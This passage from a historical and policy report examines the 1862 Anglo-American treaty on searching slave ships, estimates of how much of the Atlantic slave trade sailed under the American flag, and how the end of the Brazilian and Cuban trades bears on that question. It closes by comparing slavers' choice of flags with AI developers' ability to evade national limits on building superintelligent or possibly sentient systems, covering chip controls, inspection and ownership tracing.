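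The treaty let Britain search American ships in the same waters where British visits had caused the crisis of 1858. It also ignored the distinction between visit and search, which diplomats had argued over for twenty years. Its first article states that authorised warships "may visit" suspected ships, then sets rules for the "right of search" as though the two were the same.

### The equipment list and the courts

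The treaty's list of suspicious equipment was nearly the same as the one France had accepted in 1833, which included grated hatches, shackles and surplus water casks. The treaty added surplus matting and extended the item on rice, manioc flour and maize to food of any kind. The list was a large change for American ships, because a single item was now enough to condemn a ship with no captives aboard unless the owner could prove that he had needed it for a lawful voyage.

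A mixed court like those in the Spanish treaty of 1817 heard the case. There were to be three, at Sierra Leone, the Cape of Good Hope and New York, and a ship caught off Cuba went to New York. The courts were supposed to decide within twenty days if possible and within two months at most, but a party that asked for more time and paid for the delay could get another four months.

John Quincy Adams had told Britain in 1820 that the Constitution did not allow foreign judges to decide slave-ship cases without appeal. In 1862 Seward accepted foreign judges, an arbitrator chosen by lot and no appeal, with two of the three courts on British soil. But the mixed courts could not punish Americans. If a court condemned a ship, officials broke it up and sold the pieces, unless one of the two navies wanted to buy it. The captain and crew were sent home for trial under their own country's law, along with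 the witnesses and evidence. The government whose warship had made the capture had to free the captives and guarantee their liberty.

Article 9 also covered captains who chose to claim no nationality. If a British cruiser found an American on a slaver that had no flag or papers, or that belonged to a third country, and a court condemned the ship, he too was to be sent home for trial. An American captain like the *Rufus Soule*'s could no longer count on being landed on a beach and given a free passage home. The British would still have had to establish that he was American, and he could make that difficult.

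### Compensation

The owner of an innocent ship could claim damages on much the same terms as under the Spanish treaty of 1817, including a daily payment for delay. Unpaid awards earned interest at five per cent. The daily rate for a brig of 250 tons was £12, so the owner could claim £360 for a detention of thirty days, in addition to any other losses.

As under the French convention, the owner got nothing if the brig had carried any item on the equipment list. He also got nothing if both national judges agreed that the merchant captain's fault had misled the officer. Unlike the Spanish treaty, this one did not compensate anyone for the value of captives.

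These rules gave both sides more certainty than Aberdeen's promise of compensation had. An officer could now estimate what a mistake would cost him, and an American owner knew where to take his claim.

### April, June and the empty courtrooms

Lyons and Seward signed the treaty on 7 April 1862, and Lincoln proclaimed it on 7 June. Carlisle gives 7 June as the date of signature. Lincoln's proclamation dates the exchange of ratifications in London to 20 May, but the heading above some printed copies gives 25 May for the exchange and 7 July for the proclamation.

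The three mixed courts never tried a case, though their judges drew salaries until the two governments abolished the courts in 1870. The treaty may still have had an effect, since a slaver had little reason to pay for American papers if they no longer kept the British away. A ship that gave up its flag could also end up in an ordinary British court instead of a mixed one. But the most contested part of the treaty was never tested. Nobody found out whether an American judge would have condemned an American ship for its water casks, or how Congress would have reacted if a British arbitrator had outvoted him.

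The fears about search itself did not come true. *Chained to History* points out that British officers did not resume impressing American sailors or drive American trade from the sea. But the treaty was little tested in ordinary conditions, because the United States was at war for the treaty's first three years and its merchants were already suffering from Confederate raiders. The Cuban slave trade ended within a few years, partly because of the treaty.

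### Article 110

The rule for peacetime boarding is now in Article 110 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which states adopted in 1982. The United States has not ratified the convention, but it joined an earlier one of 1958 with a similar rule. Unless another treaty allows more, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect one of the following:

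- the ship is engaged in piracy;
- the ship is engaged in the slave trade;
- the ship is making unauthorised broadcasts, in which case only certain states may board it;
- the ship has no nationality;
- the ship really has the same nationality as the warship, even though it flies a foreign flag or refuses to show one.

Aberdeen would have recognized the procedure. The warship may send a boat under an officer to check the ship's right to its flag. If the officer is still suspicious after seeing the documents, he may examine the ship further, with all possible consideration. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship has done nothing to justify it, the shipowner is entitled to compensation.

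The visit that Aberdeen claimed has thus become a right, because states have given the consent that Webster and Cass said it needed. A naval officer may board a ship under any flag on suspicion of slave trading. But the article does not let him seize a foreign slaver, although he could seize a pirate ship, so punishing the slaver's crew is still normally a matter for the flag state. The convention also deals with ships like the *Illinois*. Under Article 92, a ship that sails under two or more flags and switches between them for convenience may not claim any of those nationalities against another state, which may treat it as having none. A ship whose crew throws its papers overboard now gives any navy grounds to board, although lawyers disagree about how far the navy may go after that.

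France used this power on 22 January 2026, when its navy boarded the oil tanker *Grinch* in the western Mediterranean because it suspected the ship was flying a false flag. The tanker had sailed from Murmansk in Russia. French maritime authorities said the ship's documents confirmed their doubts. The navy took the tanker to an anchorage near Marseille, and France released it in February after its owner paid a penalty.

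## How much of the trade the American flag protected

Estimates of how many slave ships used the American flag differ enormously. Du Bois wrote in 1896 that at least half the Atlantic slave trade sailed under the American flag by 1850, and nearly all of it in the following decade. *Blind Justice* reports that a 2012 search of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade Database, historians' collection of known slaving voyages, found only 194 voyages under the American flag between 1808 and 1861.

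### How the two figures were made

Du Bois was summarising contemporary estimates made without a full list of voyages. David Tod, the American minister to Brazil, reported in January 1850 that half the Africans landed there had arrived "through the facilities directly and indirectly afforded by the American flag". Marques points out that Tod's figure combines the role of merchants who lawfully sold ships to slave traders with that of captains who helped to load captives.

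The database search, by contrast, undercounts. It finds a voyage only if somebody recorded both the voyage and its flag, which slave traders did their best to prevent. *Blind Justice* itself warns that the figure of 194 voyages grossly understates the role of American ships, money and crews.

The records for Manoel Pinto da Fonseca, the leading slave trader in Rio de Janeiro in the late 1840s, give an idea of how much is missing. Marques found evidence of 43 voyages that Fonseca and his brother Joaquim organised. Eleven were under the Brazilian flag, nine under the American and two under the Portuguese, while the other 21 are listed with no flag. A search for American voyages would find nine, but if the 21 had the same mixture of flags as the rest, the true number was about eighteen. Some slavers did sail without colours, though, so nine could also be right.

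Ships also changed flags during voyages. The *Venus* left Cuba as an American ship and came back as a Portuguese one, so a list with one flag per voyage omits one of the two. The names of owners are no more reliable. Frederick Drinkwater, a shipmaster from Portland, appears as the owner of five ships that landed captives in Cuba in 1857 and 1858. The American vice-consul in Havana reported that Drinkwater bought them while working for, or in business with, a Spanish trader named Antonio Cabarga.

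### Scaling up the records

Marques dealt with the gaps by assuming that the missing voyages resembled the recorded ones. According to the database's estimates, slave ships bound for places other than Brazil, mainly Cuba, took 216,797 people from Africa between 1851 and 1866. He divided this by an average of 614.2 people per ship and got 353 voyages. He knew where 89 of the ships were built, and his percentages imply that 79 of these came from American yards. The same proportion of 353 gives 313 voyages by American-built slave ships.

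He estimated the flags in the same way. For 1855 to 1858 he seems to have had 46 voyages with a known flag, of which 31, or 67 per cent, were American. Even if those 46 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 54 to 81 per cent. They probably were not, because a ship that a warship stopped or a consul reported was more likely to leave a record.

The table combines his estimates, which date from 2013.

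| Destination | Years | Captives | Under the American flag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1840–1844 | 128,817 | 8,195 | 6% |
| Brazil | 1845–1849 | 245,058 | 30,849 | 13% |
| Mainly Cuba | 1851–1854 | 51,682 | 10,528 | 20% |
| Mainly Cuba | 1855–1858 | 49,167 | 33,134 | 67% |
| Mainly Cuba | 1859–1862 | 100,138 | 73,377 | 73% |
| Mainly Cuba | 1863–1866 | 15,569 | 3,114 | 20% |

The Brazilian figures count people landed in the southeast and in Bahia, which together received 92 per cent of the country's arrivals in the 1840s. The later figures count people embarked in Africa, not all of whom reached Cuba. The steamer *City of Norfolk*, for example, took 987 people from Whydah and had only 562 left to sell. These later voyages are classified by the flag the ship flew when it set out for Africa. Most slavers gave up the American flag before loading captives, so the people counted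 in the last four rows did not necessarily cross the Atlantic under it.

If these estimates are roughly right, Du Bois put the American share much too high. In the late 1840s the American flag covered about an eighth of the people landed in Brazil, and from 1851 to 1858 it covered 43 per cent of those embarked for other places. His figures fit American-built ships far better. According to Marques, such ships made 58 per cent of the slaving voyages to Brazil between 1831 and 1850 and 89 per cent of the later voyages to other places. The reports Du Bois used may not have separated ships built in America from ships flying its flag. The difference mattered because a Baltimore schooner bought by a Brazilian and registered in Brazil had no more protection from British search than any other Brazilian ship.

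The figure of 194 voyages is too low. The estimates in the table correspond to about 270 voyages under the American flag, and they exclude the Cuban trade before 1851. Around 1839, more than a third of the ships leaving Havana for Africa flew American colours.

The table also shows that the flag's share did not rise and fall with the size of the trade. Slavers landed about 49,000 people a year in Brazil in the late 1840s, when few of them used the American flag. In the four years when the flag's share was highest, they embarked about 25,000 people a year, mainly for Cuba.

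### Ships that carried no captives

The American ships that dealers in Brazil chartered to carry goods to Africa usually came back without cargo. British consuls listed these ships together with the slavers, so the lists give an upper limit for how much the slave trade used the American flag, directly or indirectly. At Rio de Janeiro between 1845 and 1849, American ships made 66 of the 217 recorded departures for Africa and 49 of the 131 recorded arrivals.

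Ships under the Brazilian flag made 74 departures but only 28 arrivals. Many of the missing ships were probably slavers that landed their captives on a quiet part of the coast. American ships were more likely to return openly because more of them had nothing to hide when they got back. In the late 1840s the American flag therefore covered about 15 per cent of the captives landed in the southeast, but about a third of Rio's recorded shipping to and from Africa.

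An American search treaty might not have stopped these supply ships. Sardinia had granted Britain a right of search in 1834, yet Sardinian ships made 121 of the 502 recorded departures from Bahia for Africa in the 1840s, while American ships made 49. A British officer could search a Sardinian ship for shackles and slave decks, but a cargo of rum and tobacco was ordinary trade. When Lord Palmerston complained in 1849, the Sardinian foreign minister answered that a ban on carrying such goods would have to apply to every country's ships. British manufacturers also supplied many of the trade goods, and Parliament was unwilling to stop them.

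### Was American consent the missing piece?

*Chained to History* cites the view that only American consent was necessary "to complete the international cordon around the slave trade". On this view, the other important maritime states had accepted search, and slavers escaped because the United States had not.

At least one other flag, that of France, protected slavers. France had replaced the right of search with patrols by its own navy in 1845. According to a report that reached Washington in February 1864, Spaniards were carrying on the trade under the French flag, and evasion was fairly easy because the French squadron was busy elsewhere.

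A better version of the argument is that the American flag mattered most because it was easy to get and hard for the British to challenge. The ends of the Brazilian and Cuban trades provide a rough test. Brazil stopped importing slaves while the United States still refused to let the British search its ships, and Cuba stopped after the United States had agreed to searches.

### Brazil after 1850

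Brazil seldom enforced its 1831 ban on importing slaves. When Britain's treaty right to search Brazilian ships lapsed in 1845, Parliament passed an Act that let British cruisers keep seizing Brazilian slave ships and let British courts condemn them.

This did not stop the trade. Landings in the southeast and Bahia nearly doubled between the first and second halves of the 1840s, and the Brazilian flag's share of them rose from 53 to 73 per cent. So slavers carried most of their captives under a flag the British could lawfully search. Fear that the trade would soon end may have made planters buy more while they could, and landings might have been higher without the seizures. But since searching Brazilian ships did not stop the trade, also searching ships under the American flag, which covered an eighth of it, probably would not have stopped it either.

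In June 1850 British warships began seizing slavers in Brazilian harbours and coastal waters, where only Brazil had authority. On 4 September the Brazilian parliament passed a new law against the trade, and this time the government enforced it. The number of enslaved Africans landed in Brazil fell from more than 50,000 in 1849 to a few thousand in 1851, and the trade was almost over by 1852.

Much of the work took place on shore. The police drew up lists of suspects, intercepted letters between dealers and hired Joaquim Alcoforado, a former slave trader who had been selling information to the British. The government deported some of the biggest traders, including Fonseca. Only one of the almost 400 people on the police lists was clearly American, a broker named George Marsden, whom the police arrested in 1853 over the slaver *Camargo*.

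These measures also made American law easier to enforce. For years Tod had been sure that two American captains, Joshua Clapp and Frank Smith, were supplying slavers with ships and papers, but nobody would testify against them. By June 1851 both had left Brazil. Tod reported that witnesses had begun to talk, so he finally had enough evidence to convict them.

None of this required a right to search American ships. American papers could still get a slaver past a British cruiser off Africa, but they were much less useful when the captives were hard to land and sell in Brazil.

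Historians disagree about how much credit Britain deserves for Brazil's suppression of the trade in 1850. Marques describes British pressure as the catalyst. Others put more weight on fear of slave revolts, and planters who had just bought very large numbers of people may have been readier to accept a ban. The timing suggests the British raids mattered, since the Brazilian government had tolerated the trade for years and acted within three months of the first raids. But keeping the trade closed after the warships left required a government willing to arrest and deport powerful men.

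Some of these men moved their business to Cuba. Portuguese traders from Brazil and Africa set up in New York, bought American ships there and worked with Cuban financiers. Marsden joined them after Brazil deported him. But Cuba never took as many captives as Brazil had, so closing the Brazilian market greatly reduced the Atlantic trade even though part of it moved.

### Cuba and the flag after 1858

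The best evidence that American consent mattered comes from Cuba. After Britain gave up its claim to board American ships in June 1858, British captains became much more reluctant to stop them. From 1859 to 1862, slavers made an estimated 143 voyages, up from 90 in the previous four years. Ships under the American flag accounted for 44 of the 53 extra voyages. Slave prices in Cuba were already rising, which would have encouraged more voyages under any flag, but the greater safety of sailing with American papers probably explains part of the increase.

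The trade then collapsed, from about 100,000 people embarked in 1859–1862 to fewer than 16,000 in 1863–1866. The number embarked on American-flagged ships fell by 96 per cent, as one would expect if slavers thought the treaty of 1862 had made American papers useless.

But the number of people embarked on ships under other flags also fell, from about 26,800 to 12,500, although the treaty had not changed the position of those flags. Something else must have been reducing the trade, because if the loss of the American flag had been the only new difficulty, some traders would have switched to other flags and that number should have risen.

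### New York, Havana and Madrid

After Abraham Lincoln's government took office in March 1861, slave-trade prosecutions, which had often failed, began to succeed. Nathaniel Gordon, the captain of the slaver *Erie*, had landed captives in Brazil in the early 1850s. An American warship caught him off Africa in 1860 with 897 people aboard. A first trial in New York failed to convict him. The new district attorney, Delafield Smith, then sent detectives to the docks of New York and Boston to find members of Gordon's crew. Four sailors testified that Gordon was still in command after the captives came aboard, and the jury convicted him in twenty minutes. He was hanged on 21 February 1862, more than six weeks before the search treaty was signed.

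In December 1861, a British informant in New York reported that slave traders were fleeing abroad to avoid arrest. Slavers made an estimated 46 voyages from American ports between 1859 and 1862, but only one in the next four years. Many traders began fitting out their ships in Europe instead. John Machado, one of the leading organisers in New York, reportedly sent eight ships to Spain and Portugal, where American consuls detained seven of them. Marques estimates that there were 23 slaving voyages from 1863 to 1866, 19 of which started in Europe.

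Marques does not settle how much the treaty reduced slavers' use of the American flag. He writes that they were already using it much less by the time the treaty was ratified, but later gives the treaty more credit than the New York prosecutions for the flag's near disappearance. His four-year totals don't isolate the treaty's effect, because a single period covers Gordon's execution, the treaty and the busy years before them.

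Spanish policy was changing too. An earlier attempt to suppress the trade had shown that a determined governor could disrupt it. In 1854 the Marquis of Pezuela, the captain-general of Cuba, let officials seize newly landed Africans even on the plantations, where planters had thought themselves safe. James Smith, an American slave captain whom a New York court convicted that year, told an interviewer that Pezuela had taken a cargo of captives worth $220,000 from him. Smith thought Pezuela would have stopped the trade if he had stayed in office. But Spain replaced him within a year, and Smith said the trade was soon flourishing again.

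Two later captains-general, Francisco Serrano and Domingo Dulce, wanted to end the trade because they thought it endangered slavery itself. In 1863 Dulce deported two prominent Cuban traders, Antonio Durañona and Francisco Tuero, along with at least eight Portuguese. He complained that the law still kept his officials from searching plantations for newly landed captives. Spain passed a stronger law only in 1867, when the trade had nearly disappeared. One ship landed 700 people in 1866, and at least one more got through in 1867.

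The American Civil War led Lincoln's government to agree to search, and it also strengthened the Spanish and Cuban reformers who wanted to stop the trade. Any account of what would have happened without the treaty is therefore largely guesswork.

### Closing a flag and closing a market

When a flag stopped protecting slavers, they could pay for another one. In the earlier invented example, losing the use of American papers after August 1839 would have cost a trader $4,000. That loss would not have ended many voyages, because the captives were worth $220,000. Closing the market put that $220,000 at risk, whatever flag the ship had flown.

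This is why Brazil could end its trade without American consent. Flags still mattered, because an open flag reduced captures and made voyages more profitable. The Cuban figures for 1859 to 1862 suggest that this could increase the number of people taken from Africa by tens of thousands. While Spanish officials in Cuba were taking bribes, searching ships was one of the few things Britain could do against the trade without invading the island.

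Closing a market was also difficult, because it depended on the government whose subjects were buying the slaves. Brazil acted only after British ships had violated its waters, and Pezuela's campaign lasted only as long as his appointment. Flag states could at least act without waiting for the authorities in Rio or Havana.

Neither case can show what American consent would have achieved in 1824, when the Senate spoiled the first search convention, or in 1842. Brazil and Cuba were both still buying enslaved Africans then, and slavers could use several other flags. An earlier treaty would have made voyages riskier and probably saved some people from being taken. But slavers who lost the protection of one flag in the 1830s soon found another, and many would probably have done the same if they had lost the American one.

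## How choice of jurisdiction could weaken limits on creating AI

A company that builds AI may be able to choose which country's law applies to it, as slave traders did by choosing a flag. Arranging an activity to fall under the law that restricts it least is called jurisdictional arbitrage. It could weaken limits on creating AI, which are bans, pauses or licence requirements on building a class of system, not rules about selling or using it.

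Some people want to bar AI systems that might be able to feel. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global moratorium on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Others want to halt work on much more capable systems because they doubt that anyone could control them. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also halt other advanced AI work until a new federal agency had set rules for it.

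Nussbaum's *Offshore* (2023) likens AI companies to shipowners who register in Panama or Liberia to avoid costly safety rules. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 article by Tshilidzi Marwala for United Nations University, likens them to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. Neither mentions the slave trade, which this report treats as a closer comparison, but only for enforcement. The captives on a slave ship were unmistakably people, while nobody knows whether any AI system can feel.

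### Which state's law would apply

Unlike a ship at sea, an AI project may fall under the laws of several countries, because its developer can be based in one, rent computers in another and sell in a third.

A rule based on where a developer is registered works much like a ship's flag. It covers the company wherever its computers are, but the company may be able to register in another country. A government can partly close this gap by applying the rule to its citizens too. The American Act of 1820 applied to Americans who served on foreign slave ships, and a similar law could apply to an engineer who joined a forbidden project abroad, at least once he came home.

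A rule based on where the computers are is easier to enforce, because a data centre is in some country's territory and that country's officials can enter it without a treaty. Foreign officials need the host country's consent, whatever they suspect.

The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to AI systems supplied in the EU, including those from foreign companies, and in some cases to systems abroad whose results people use there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways around the Act, reports that some commentators see its rules for foreign providers as an attempt to stop developers avoiding it by moving themselves or their systems abroad, but argues that similar ways to avoid it remain.

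The main gap in using a market rule to limit creation is that the rule applies only when a system is sold or used inside the market. If a company builds a system outside the EU and uses it only in its own laboratory, the Act covers little of that work.

The table shows which projects a country, A, could reach with each kind of rule. B is a country with no limit.

| Project | Rule based on the developer's seat | Rule based on the computers | Rule based on the market |
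|---|---|---|---|
| Seat in A, computers in B, sells in A | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Seat in B, computers in A, sells only in B | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| Seat in B, computers in B, sells in A | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Seat in B, computers in B, sells only in B or not at all | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Even if A adopted all three rules, it would have no authority over the last project without B's consent, just as Britain needed other governments' consent after *Le Louis*.

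### Do developers move?

Nussbaum expected relocation to defeat most AI rules. A company could register in one country, license its software from another, rent computers in a third and bank its profits in a fourth, as people who hide money already do. He pointed out that shipowners do this with huge ships that anyone can track, so software owners should find it easier. He admitted that the best systems then belonged to large firms with a lot to lose, but he expected models to get smaller and spread to less careful owners.

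Danny Tobey, who heads the AI practice at the law firm DLA Piper, made a related argument in June 2026 on an investment forum's website. He compared strict local regulation to squeezing a balloon, which swells somewhere else. His firm advises companies that would have to follow such rules, and the forum's business is attracting investment, so neither is neutral, but the argument may still be right.

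The evidence so far mostly concerns companies keeping products out of a market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold report that Google and Meta left China rather than comply with its censorship laws, and that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Nussbaum cites OpenAI, which temporarily cut off ChatGPT in Italy. None of these examples involves a laboratory moving abroad to build something its own country had forbidden.

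Laboratories' behavior so far tells us little about what they would do under a ban, because neither the United States nor China has a law against building more capable systems. Similarly, Cuban slavers had little use for Portuguese papers until Spain's treaty of 1835 made it dangerous to sail under the Spanish flag.

Governments may also attract developers without meaning to help anyone evade a ban. In January 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures. Lancieri and colleagues thought companies might see the order as a reason to move operations to the United States, though they name no company that did.

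Computing can also move for other reasons. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that American communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures in November 2026 and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Voters worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. Such votes may send data centres to other towns, but they don't limit what a developer trains there.

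### A game between governments and companies

Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a sequence of choices:

1. A government decides whether to regulate.
2. Companies decide whether to comply or evade.
3. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, perhaps by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
4. Companies that find the rules too costly can leave the market altogether.

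When the model includes many governments, it has four possible results. States may accept different rules and some evasion. They may agree on common rules. A single large market may set the standard for everyone, as when Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Or each state may insist on its own rules so firmly that companies have to build a separate product for each.

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off. Companies can exploit differences between countries' rules if governments tolerate them, but governments that strictly enforce their own rules against everyone split the market and lose the savings of building one product for the world. Groups of like-minded states might agree on common rules, though conflicting interests will make this harder. Lancieri and colleagues think that worldwide agreement and a European standard for everyone are both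 unlikely in the near future. They expect states to protect their independence over things like computing and training data, and to cooperate where it benefits them.

The model fits product rules better than it fits limits on creating AI. When a company withdraws a product from Europe, Europeans lose the product but avoid its risks. If the company goes on building a system that nobody can control, Europeans face its risks whether or not it is sold in Europe. If a system can suffer, it suffers just as much in a country with no rule against creating it.

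Competition between jurisdictions also has defenders. Lancieri and colleagues accept that different rules can reflect different values, and say that having different rules can work well when compliance is cheap. Tobey thinks regulation should involve less procedure and adapt faster. Developers' ability to leave can encourage this, because a government will notice if companies leave to avoid waiting years for a licence that serves no purpose. Nobody knows yet which AI rules work, so we can learn from countries that try different ones.

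This is a good argument when a country bears most of the consequences of its own leniency. If it allows poor AI tutors in its schools, its own pupils learn less and their parents can complain. But in the slave trade, merchants in Havana and Rio made the profits, while the people harmed had been taken from Africa and had no say in Spanish or Brazilian law. A dangerous AI system could likewise harm people in countries that never agreed to it, and a sentient one would have no vote in any country.

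### Letting inspectors in

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, already consents to inspection on a small scale. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October 2026 the company has given six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, nearly the same access to new models as its employees have.

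But the company agreed to the arrangement, like a captain who lets a naval officer come aboard but could have refused. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American law to require something similar. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for such a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes these principles, which include evaluators working inside each company, independent safety tests, and government power to block a model that fails the tests.

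Neither arrangement would let one country inspect another's laboratories. To allow that, governments would have to agree on who may inspect, what grounds they need, which country's court decides, and who pays if inspectors shut down a harmless project for a month. The old search treaties dealt with similar questions. Governments would also need to protect trade secrets, because an inspector who finds nothing wrong could still learn how a rival trains its models. This is more valuable than anything a British officer was likely to learn from searching a ship full of palm oil.

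Britain's experience with Prussia suggests getting countries to agree to inspection early. A country with no large AI developers could agree today with little to lose. If a developer later brought jobs and tax revenue, the same government might find it much harder to agree.

### Finding out who is behind a project

AI projects could have false owners, as slave ships did, because the company that signs for the computers may not be the one that controls the work.

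Marwala proposes that developers keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored each model. Countries would recognise one another's safety certificates, and a developer without proper records could not sell its system. These passports resemble a ship's papers and share their main weakness. British officers read the papers of the *Venus* and let it go. A passport would be useful only if somebody checked it against the developer's computers and staff, and a developer that never meant to sell its system would not need one.

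The judges who condemned the *Eliza Davidson* did better by asking who had paid for the voyage. An AI regulator could similarly ask who pays for the computing, who gives the instructions and who will keep the finished model. Nussbaum suggests giving large technology companies duties like those banks have to prevent money laundering. A company that rents out computers would then have to find out who its customer really is. He doubts the effort would work very well, because action against money laundering has had limited success.

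Insiders could help enforce limits on creating AI. Nussbaum expects to rely on whistleblowers, and slaver crews sometimes turned on their captains, as on the *Mary Ann*. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies publicly supported the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity". A company with such employees would find it hard to keep a forbidden project secret, though it could try to hire only people who approved of the project.

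### Each government and its own developers

Governments could avoid foreign inspectors by each policing the companies on its own soil, much as British and American warships cruised together and each searched ships under its own flag. This would protect secrets and national pride, but it would work only if every government wanted the limit enforced. Navy Secretary Abel Upshur ordered the Africa Squadron to put American trade ahead of suppressing the slave trade. A government that sees AI mainly as a race with its rivals could give its safety agency similar orders and still claim to have kept an agreement.

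An agreement on AI that measured compliance by the number of inspectors or the money spent could repeat the mistake of the 1842 treaty, which measured it by the number of guns. A requirement to visit a set number of large data centres, and to share the results with the other governments, would be harder to meet with a token effort.

Amodei is asking for this kind of domestic control but does not want a pause. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. His second essay, quoted by Common Dreams, called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Representative Casar answered that slowing down was not enough and that Congress had to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

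Amodei is worried about Chinese developers already in China, which is a different problem from American developers moving there. The slave trade had both kinds of problem. Cuban traders used the American flag to escape British searches, while most Brazilian traders in the late 1840s used their own. Tighter rules on who may use a flag would have hindered the Cubans but not the Brazilians. Similarly, a law that stopped American laboratories from moving abroad would not slow a Chinese one. Amodei also has a commercial interest in a rule that slows his competitors without stopping his own company, Anthropic, although it has accepted some delay, including at least six weeks before it begins training its next model.

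### Chips as equipment

An equipment clause for AI would probably have to cover large stocks of specialised chips. A developer needs thousands of these chips to train an advanced model, and they are expensive and use a lot of electricity.

According to Landes, the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a round figure for a good chip of recent years. In a day it would perform about 3.5 × 10^19, so the developer would need:

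10^25 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 290,000 chip-days

That is 10,000 chips running for 29 days, or 1,000 chips for about 290. Either would be hard to explain as a hobby.

Those who think a limit could hold put much of their hope in AI chips, because few companies can make them, whereas any blacksmith could make shackles. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces most of the leading designs, largely with machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML. A few governments could therefore track where large numbers of chips go. The Sanders and Casar bill would make it American policy to use export controls, coordination with allies and international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

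The United States already restricts chip exports, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that its aim is to keep its technological lead over China, and that it has licensed some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors. ("SI", for superintelligence, is Trump's name for AI.) On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. The signatories listed in ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* include Japan, South Korea and Britain, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands.

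These controls show that governments can restrict the supply of chips, but not that they would accept the same restriction on themselves. China would have good reason to distrust a system run by its main rival, much as French deputies distrusted the Royal Navy in 1842. American controls also encourage China to make its own chips, and if it succeeds, the suppliers will no longer be few or friendly to one another.

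A chip rule would face practical difficulties too. Companies use the same chips for creating AI as for running ordinary chatbots and doing scientific research, just as palm-oil merchants used the same casks as slavers. A chip owner might keep a record of how the chips had been used and let inspectors check it, which would serve the same purpose as the merchants' customs certificate. Governments would also have to keep revising the threshold. If better methods let a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing, 1,000 chips could do in 29 days what had taken 10,000 chips the same time.

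Inspectors have to find the chips before or during training, because a finished model is a set of files that somebody can copy and send abroad. The Sanders and Casar bill would have its new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Breaking up a condemned slave ship put it out of use for good, but officials who destroyed a model could not be sure they had found every copy. A copy would still need chips to run on, though usually far fewer than training did.

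### Closing the market to a developer

States could also try to close their markets, as Brazil eventually did to slavers, by refusing to buy from anyone who broke a limit.

The effect of a ban depends on whether the countries that keep the limit ban only the forbidden system or the developer itself. A hypothetical developer might earn $100 billion a year, $40 billion of it in those countries. If they ban only the system, the developer can keep selling its older models there and use the new one elsewhere, so it may lose nothing. If they ban the developer, it loses the $40 billion, and the new system would have to increase its remaining $60 billion of sales by two-thirds just to make up the loss. The developer would compare costs much as a slave trader did when choosing a flag, but losing a large market costs far more than a set of Portuguese papers.

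Yet slave traders made money only by selling the people they carried, while an AI developer may gain a great deal from a system it never sells, above all by using it to design the next one. Amodei takes this seriously enough to suggest a 60-to-90-day wait before companies may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. An army that built a system for its own use would care even less about foreign customers.

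### What would an inspector look for?

An inspector looking for a sentient AI system would have no evidence comparable to the testimony of Enjahe, the boy from the *Eliza Davidson*. A chatbot can write that it is suffering, but it learned to write from human text, so this is weak evidence that it suffers.

Researchers look for features that might go with feeling. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, an essay on AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, lists several that current systems usually lack, such as a body, the ability to keep learning, and certain ways of feeding information back through the system. Most people in the field doubt that today's systems have feelings that matter morally. The essay says that work on defining and testing for such features is at an early stage, so two honest inspectors with different theories of consciousness could examine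 the same system and disagree about whether a ban covered it.

The chip rule would not help much either. A large number of chips is a reasonable sign of a very capable system, but nobody has shown that a system needs a lot of computing power to feel. A small laboratory working on artificial pain might own fewer chips than a bank.

A ban that depended on finding a sentient system could also do harm. Under the early search treaties, crews threw captives overboard to avoid being caught with them. A developer who suspected that its system could suffer would likewise have a reason to hide the signs or delete the system before anyone tested it. The essay warns that developers might exploit loopholes in the definitions and make the regulated features harder for everyone to detect. It prefers gentler measures, including higher taxes on systems with more of the features, extra tests above certain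 levels, and licences. A developer might then leave those features out because complying would cost more. It could still avoid the tax by moving to another country, and the essay accepts that Western governments and campaigners are probably better placed to influence Western developers than Chinese ones.

A limit on creating sentient AI would be worth having even if it stopped only some projects. The essay compares prevention to a vaccine, which does a lot of good even when some people still fall ill. If a limit stops nine out of ten projects of similar size, it prevents about nine-tenths of the possible suffering. Similarly, each slave ship captured could keep hundreds of people free.

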